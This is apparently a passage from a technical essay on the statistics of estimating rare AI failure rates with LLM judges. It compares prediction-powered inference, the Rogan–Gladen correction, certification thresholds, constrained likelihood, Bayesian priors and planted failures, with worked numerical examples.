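In 98% of samples, they find no missed failures. The estimate is then close to 0.06%, and the normal interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.08%, below the true rate of 0.1%. In the other 2%, they find a missed failure that counts 20,000 times and raises the estimate to about 2.06%, twenty times the true rate. The estimates still average 0.1% over all samples, but their variance is eight times that of an estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen human labels, and the interval contains the true rate only 2% of the time.

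The same pattern appears in work on rare failures that uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a distribution where failures are more common and then re-weights them. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often models write code that fails executable tests, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Most of its estimates agree well with direct counts, but where coverage is lowest, the importance-sampling estimates are far too low, or far too high when a rare failure turns up once and dominates the estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also reports underestimates. When importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rarest events, it often finds none and gives an estimate of zero.

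Tuning λ doesn't help, because the missed failure in the example counts 20,000 times even at λ = 0. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen sampling probabilities can make their estimate less accurate than one from randomly chosen human labels alone. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) guards against this by using robust optimisation to choose probabilities that allow for poor estimates of the judge's uncertainty. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an adaptation of this method beat random selection after the same pilot for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but it beat simple proportional sampling within score bins for only four.

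A cruder safeguard is to use half the human labels on a random sample of all outputs and choose which outputs get the other half. Each failure then counts at most about twice as much as it would in a fully random sample, so the variance is at most about twice that of the human-only estimate, however wrong the developer is about the judge. In the example above, if the chosen half still went almost entirely to flagged outputs, the multiplier would be 1.3 instead of one eighth.

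## Certification tests that estimate the judge's error rates

In the running example without false alarms, the judge flags 0.06% of a million outputs. A developer who knew that the judge catches 60% of failures could divide 0.06% by 60% to get a failure rate of 0.1%. This estimate would have about 600 times less variance than one from 1,000 human labels. PPI cannot use this knowledge. Competing methods estimate or assume the judge's recall and false alarm rate, and much of their appeal comes from gains of this size. At a failure rate of one in a thousand, those gains depend on evidence about the judge from outside the human-labeled sample.

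### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rearranging the formula for the flag rate gives

$$p=\theta r+(1-\theta)f=f+\theta(r-f)$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In the 20% example from the start, the judge caught 126 of 210 failures and flagged 8 of 790 acceptable outputs, so its estimated recall is 0.600 and its estimated false alarm rate is 0.010. With a flag rate of 0.128, the formula gives the true failure rate of 0.200.

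The denominator, r − f, is Youden's J, a common summary of how well a test separates two groups. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes earlier work in epidemiology which found that the estimator's variance grows as 1/J² and that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw flag rate.

The numerator is also a source of error when failures are rare. With f = 0.01, the flag rate is 0.01059, and only their difference, 0.00059, carries information about failures. One more or one fewer false alarm among the 1,000 human-labelled outputs changes the estimate by 0.0017, or 1.7 times the failure rate.

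If the judge raises no false alarms, the difficulty is estimating recall. In 55% of human samples, the experts find no failure that the judge caught, so estimated recall is either undefined or zero, and the formula can't divide by it. In another 30%, the judge caught every failure the experts found, so estimated recall is 100% and the "corrected" failure rate is just the flag rate of 0.06%.

### A threshold for the flag rate

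Feng and colleagues turn the same relationship into a certification test. Let θ₀ be the highest tolerable failure rate. A model exactly at that limit would have a flag rate of

$$p_0=f+(r-f)\,\theta_0$$

The developer estimates r and f from the human labels and certifies the model if the observed flag rate is far enough below the estimated p₀. For a 5% risk of error, the flag rate must be below

$$\hat p_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_0(1-\hat p_0)}{N}+\theta_0^2\,\frac{\hat r(1-\hat r)}{n_{\text{fail}}}+(1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{\hat f(1-\hat f)}{n_{\text{ok}}}}$$

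where the experts found n_fail failures and n_ok acceptable outputs. The three terms under the root allow for chance in the flag rate, in the estimate of recall and in the estimate of the false alarm rate. A million judge labels make the first term tiny but do nothing for the other two.

Feng and colleagues also derive when this test is more likely to pass a good model than a test on the human labels alone. In large samples the condition is

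$$(r-f)^2>\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\frac{\theta_0^2\,r(1-r)}{\theta}+\frac{(1-\theta_0)^2f(1-f)}{1-\theta}\right]$$

Take a model just under the limit, so that θ is close to θ₀, and let both be small. The condition becomes approximately

$$r^2>r(1-r)+\frac{f}{\theta}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f<\theta\,r(2r-1)$$

To improve on human labels alone, a judge that raises no false alarms must catch more than half of all failures. If it catches 60% (r = 0.6), its false alarm rate must be below 0.12θ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, that is about one false alarm in 8,000 acceptable outputs, while the judge in the running example raises about 80 in the same number. With plain PPI, the judge can raise five times as many false alarms before the estimate becomes worse than one from human labels alone.

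The judge needs higher recall when the model's true failure rate is far below the limit. With f = 0, it must catch more than 80% of failures if the true rate is half the limit, and more than 99% if it is a tenth of the limit. The threshold multiplies the uncertainty about recall by θ₀, so this term doesn't shrink as the model improves. The 80% and 99% figures are somewhat too strict, because when the failure rate is well below the limit, the proof assumes a smaller standard error for the human-only test than that test actually uses.

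PPI can work with a weaker judge because it uses more of the information in the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the labels to estimate the judge's recall and false alarm rate, but doesn't use the number of failures they contain. In large samples without false alarms, its multiplier at recall r is r/(1−r), compared with 1/(1−r) for PPI. At 60% recall, the multipliers are 1.5 for Rogan–Gladen and 2.5 for PPI, and the relative gap becomes small only when the judge is nearly perfect.

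This is consistent with the experiments of Feng and colleagues, in which PPI usually passed more good models than their test did, except with some very accurate judges. They accept this loss of power because their test lets the developer see how good the judge is and helps in choosing one. A version of their test that was given the judge's true error rates outperformed every other method, by a margin they call the "Oracle Gap".

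Those experiments involved common failures. The simulations used 100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerable failure rate of 25%, for models that failed between 1% and 50% of the time. A model at that limit would show about 25 failures among the 100 human labels. The simulations at the 1% end test only whether a model that rarely fails passes a lenient limit. In the tests on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers, the limit varied from 1% to 99%, but the dataset determined the model's failure rate.

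### One failure to estimate recall from

At a failure rate of 0.1%, 1,000 human labels contain one failure on average. Estimating a recall of 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 failures, and therefore about 92,000 randomly chosen human labels.

The test doesn't become cautious when it has so little evidence. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the model fails exactly that often, so it should pass at most 5% of the time. The judge has 60% recall and no false alarms, and its flag rate is 0.06%. The most common human samples lead to these decisions:

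| Failures in the human sample | Probability | Estimated recall | Flag rate must be below | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | None | No threshold | No |
| One, caught | 22.1% | 100% | 0.095% | Yes |
| One, missed | 14.7% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Two, both caught | 6.6% | 100% | 0.095% | Yes |
| Two, one missed | 8.8% | 50% | −0.008% | No |

If the judge caught the only failure in the sample, the estimated recall is 100% and its estimated variance is zero, so the test treats the judge as perfect. Over all samples, the test certifies this model 30% of the time. It does worse, certifying the model 52% of the time, if the developer responds to a sample without failures by labelling more outputs until one turns up.

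The theorem that Feng and colleagues describe as a finite-sample guarantee bounds this error by 5% plus terms that shrink with the square root of each sample size, including the number of labelled failures. With only one labelled failure, the extra term can be large enough to make the bound uninformative. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise when failures are rare, and suggest that Clopper–Pearson bounds could help.

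An exact version is easy to build. Caught failures can't outnumber flags, so θr ≤ p, and the failure rate θ is at most the flag rate p divided by a lower bound on recall r. After one caught failure and no misses, the exact 95% lower bound on recall is 5%, which limits the failure rate only to 1.2%, while the human labels alone limit it to 0.47%. After two caught failures and no misses, the limit is 0.27%, compared with 0.63% from the human labels alone. But this bound is tighter than the human-only one in only about an eighth of samples, and in the 55% without a caught failure it doesn't limit the failure rate at all.

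### Restricting recall to a plausible range

With so few failures, a developer might at least rule out implausible values of the judge's recall. Feng and colleagues tried this in an appendix and found that it helped most when human labels were scarcest. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) bases a method called constrained maximum likelihood on this idea.

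The method finds the values of θ, r and f that make the observed labels most probable. A human-labelled output is a caught failure with probability θr, a missed failure with probability θ(1−r), a false alarm with probability (1−θ)f and a correct pass with probability (1−θ)(1−f). An output that only the judge has labelled is flagged with probability p. Both r and f must stay inside their own 75% intervals, which are calculated from the same human labels and a uniform prior that treats every value as equally likely beforehand.

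Shen and colleagues compare the best case, in which the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly, with the case in which all three quantities come from the data without constraints. In large samples the two variances are

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\frac{N}{n}\rho^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{N}{n+N}\rho^2\right)$$

The second is the variance of PPI++ with the best λ, so modelling the judge's errors gains nothing by itself. Knowing them changes the sample multiplier completely:

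| | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and false alarm rate estimated from the human sample | 1.03 | 2.5 |
| Recall and false alarm rate known | 34 | 601 |

Collecting millions of judge labels is worthwhile only in the second row, where the multiplier keeps growing with N. But the judge's error rates must be known accurately. If a developer assumes a false alarm rate f of 0.011 when it is really 0.010, the estimate falls by 0.0017 and becomes negative. Assuming a recall of 0.7 instead of 0.6 lowers it by only about 0.00015. Shen and colleagues derive the general result that, when failures are rare, an error in the false alarm rate biases the estimate far more than an equal error in recall.

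The method gives wide intervals in the running example. After one caught failure and no misses, the 75% interval for recall runs from 0.35 to 0.94. After a sample with no failures, it runs from 0.125 to 0.875, which is the middle three quarters of the uniform prior.

The method also settles away from the middle of the interval. For the judge with no false alarms, the labels from a sample with no failures are most probable when θ is zero and every flag is a false alarm. The labels from a sample with one caught failure are most probable when recall is at the top of its interval, 0.94, and the false alarm rate is at the bottom of its own, 0.013%. The estimate is then (0.060% − 0.013%)/0.94, or 0.05%. In two thirds of all samples, the estimate is at most half the true failure rate.

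The published gains come from much easier conditions. On toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30%. The main simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%.

An appendix also tests 1% and 2%, using a judge with 99% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. Shen and colleagues emphasise that the error falls as human labels increase. Dividing their figures by the variance of the human-only estimate gives a less encouraging picture:

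| Failure rate | 25 human labels | 50 human labels | 100 human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 2% | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 37 | 50 | 60 |

At a failure rate of 50%, the method's squared error is less than a tenth of the human-only estimate's. At 1%, it is 37 to 60 times the human-only estimate's, even with a nearly perfect judge. A sample of 100 labels at a 1% failure rate contains one failure on average, as in the running example. In that setting, the method's average estimate was 1.8%, but its typical error was nearly 8 percentage points, so a small share of the simulated runs must have been very far off.

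### Prior beliefs about the judge

Bayesian versions of PPI, which Shen and colleagues describe as incorporating prior information about the predictor's errors, replace the hard limits with a prior. The prior keeps recall from being exactly 0% or 100%, which avoids both the zero-width interval and the division by zero. However, when the sample contains no failures, the prior also largely determines the estimate.

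Suppose the developer knows that the judge raises no false alarms and flags 0.06% of outputs, and finds no failures in 1,000 human-labeled outputs. Without the judge, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a 95% upper limit of 0.30%. Adding the judge, with a uniform prior on its recall, lowers the limit to 0.26%.

Another developer has the same data but believes that recall is probably about 90%, and is as confident as someone who has seen the judge catch eight failures out of eight. This developer's upper limit is 0.084%, which is below the true rate of 0.1%. The human labels barely corrected the belief, because samples without failures are common at failure rates of both 0.06% and 0.1%.

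The assumption in a Bayesian analysis is explicit, and anyone who disagrees with it can use another prior. But calling the result a 95% limit misleads readers who take it to be as safe as an exact bound. The second developer's approach would be reasonable if the prior on recall came from a large amount of relevant evidence.

### Planted failures

Testing the judge on known failures takes far fewer human labels than finding failures in a random sample. A developer can gather failures from incident reports, red-team exercises and older models, or write them by hand, then measure the judge's recall by counting how many it flags. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, finding 200 failures by random sampling would take about 200,000 human labels.

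False alarms needn't prevent this. Precision times the flag rate is the rate of caught failures, so

$$\theta=\frac{p\times\text{precision}}{r}$$

The developer can measure precision by having experts check flagged outputs, which are plentiful. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen formula, the formula that uses precision never subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate how often users jailbreak a chatbot, meaning that they get it to break its safety rules. The users are simulated, and only a small fraction are attackers. The method scores each conversation by how close a safety model's internal representation of it is to those of known jailbreaks. It estimates how often the score exceeds a threshold, then multiplies this rate by precision and divides by recall. When at least one user in a thousand was an attacker, the estimates differed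 from reference values by 2.6% on average.

The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so the close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. Wang and colleagues also measured precision and recall on labelled data from the target distribution, and refitted both before applying the method to a second style of attack. A developer with only one natural failure can't measure recall this way and would be using planted failures instead.

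Suppose the judge catches 120 of 200 planted failures, so its estimated recall is 60%. If it never raises a false alarm and flags 0.06% of a million outputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.1%. The exact 95% lower bound on recall is 54%, which gives an upper limit of 0.11% on the failure rate. The estimate is as precise as one based on human labels for 200,000 randomly chosen outputs.

If experts check 1,000 outputs flagged by the judge with a 1% false alarm rate, they confirm about 57 failures, and the estimate is as precise as one from about 50,000 random labels. Under the best two-phase design, 1,000 labels with the same judge were as informative as 2,000 random labels. No other approach comes close to these gains, and they are the best argument for using a judge when a developer can't afford tens of thousands of expert labels.

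Now suppose that the judge catches 60% of planted failures but only 20% of natural ones. The model still fails 0.1% of the time, so a judge without false alarms flags 0.02% of outputs. Dividing by 0.6 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.033%, a third of the true rate. The upper limit is 0.037%, so the developer would be confident in a bound that is little more than a third of the true rate. More planted failures of the same kind would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

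An ordinary judge can have a gap that large. Suppose it catches 80% of obvious failures and 10% of subtle ones. If five in seven planted failures are obvious, its recall on planted failures is 60%. If only one in seven natural failures is obvious, its recall on natural failures is 20%. A developer who knew the natural mix could reweight the planted set to match, but one natural failure gives almost no information about the mix. People who write planted failures will probably make too many of them obvious.

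### Whether error rates carry over

Fiedler studied a closely related shortcut, in which a developer measures a judge's error rates on one model and reuses them for another. Earlier work had shown that the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains valid under this reuse if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. That condition fails whenever some mistakes are harder to spot than others and the two models make them in different proportions.

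The test used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with two judges and two models. These values are Youden's J, which equals recall for a judge without false alarms.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

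In mathematics, the error rates carried over fairly well from one model to the other. In biology, J was three to four times as high on one model as on the other, about the same ratio as between 60% and 20% recall. The individual values of J are uncertain, and the 95% interval for the lowest includes zero, but the interval for the difference between models excludes zero for both judges. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with an interval that excluded the true value.

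Correcting with the wrong error rates can also be worse than not correcting. In Fiedler's simulations, when J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction had more bias and lower coverage than raw judge scores. PPI++ performed much better because it measures the judge's errors on the model under evaluation.

This evidence comes from two models answering the same exam questions, where wrong answers are common. It doesn't show whether a judge's recall on planted failures carries over to natural ones. Recall could carry over better than it did in the exam test if a team reproduces real incidents closely. It could also carry over worse, because only the model changed in the exam test, while planted failures may also differ from natural ones in topic, style and severity.

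Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing error rates, and notes that this uses up part of the saving. For rare failures, it could use up all of it. In the example with 20% natural recall, the developer believes that missed failures make up 0.013% of outputs, but they make up 0.08%. With a random sample of 1,000 human labels, a test at the 5% level would detect the mistake only about 19% of the time. With 10,000 labels, it would do so 96% of the time, but 2,995 labels are enough to certify a failure rate below 0.1% without a judge if none of them is a failure.

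### The lowest recall that would still be safe

When the human sample contains no failures, the judge can lower the bound only with some assumption about its recall, but that assumption can be far weaker than "natural recall equals planted recall". Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 outputs, the judge has 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and experts confirm six failures among 1,000 flagged outputs. The exact 95% upper bound on precision is then about 1.2%. Multiplying this by the 1% flag rate limits caught failures to 0.012% of outputs, so the total failure rate is below 0.1% as long as the judge catches at least 12% of natural failures.

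The developer can report that 12% next to the 60% measured on planted failures and let readers decide whether a fivefold drop is plausible. The largest difference in Fiedler's biology test was fourfold, which would leave a recall of 15%. This is a much better use of planted failures than dividing by 0.6, because the conclusion holds even if the recall estimate is far off. But it works only for models whose failure rate is well below the limit. For a model that fails 0.09% of the time, the judge's recall on real failures would have to be almost as high as on planted ones, even if the developer knew the rate of caught failures exactly. And if the developer has already used this judge as a filter, its recall on the remaining failures could be close to zero.
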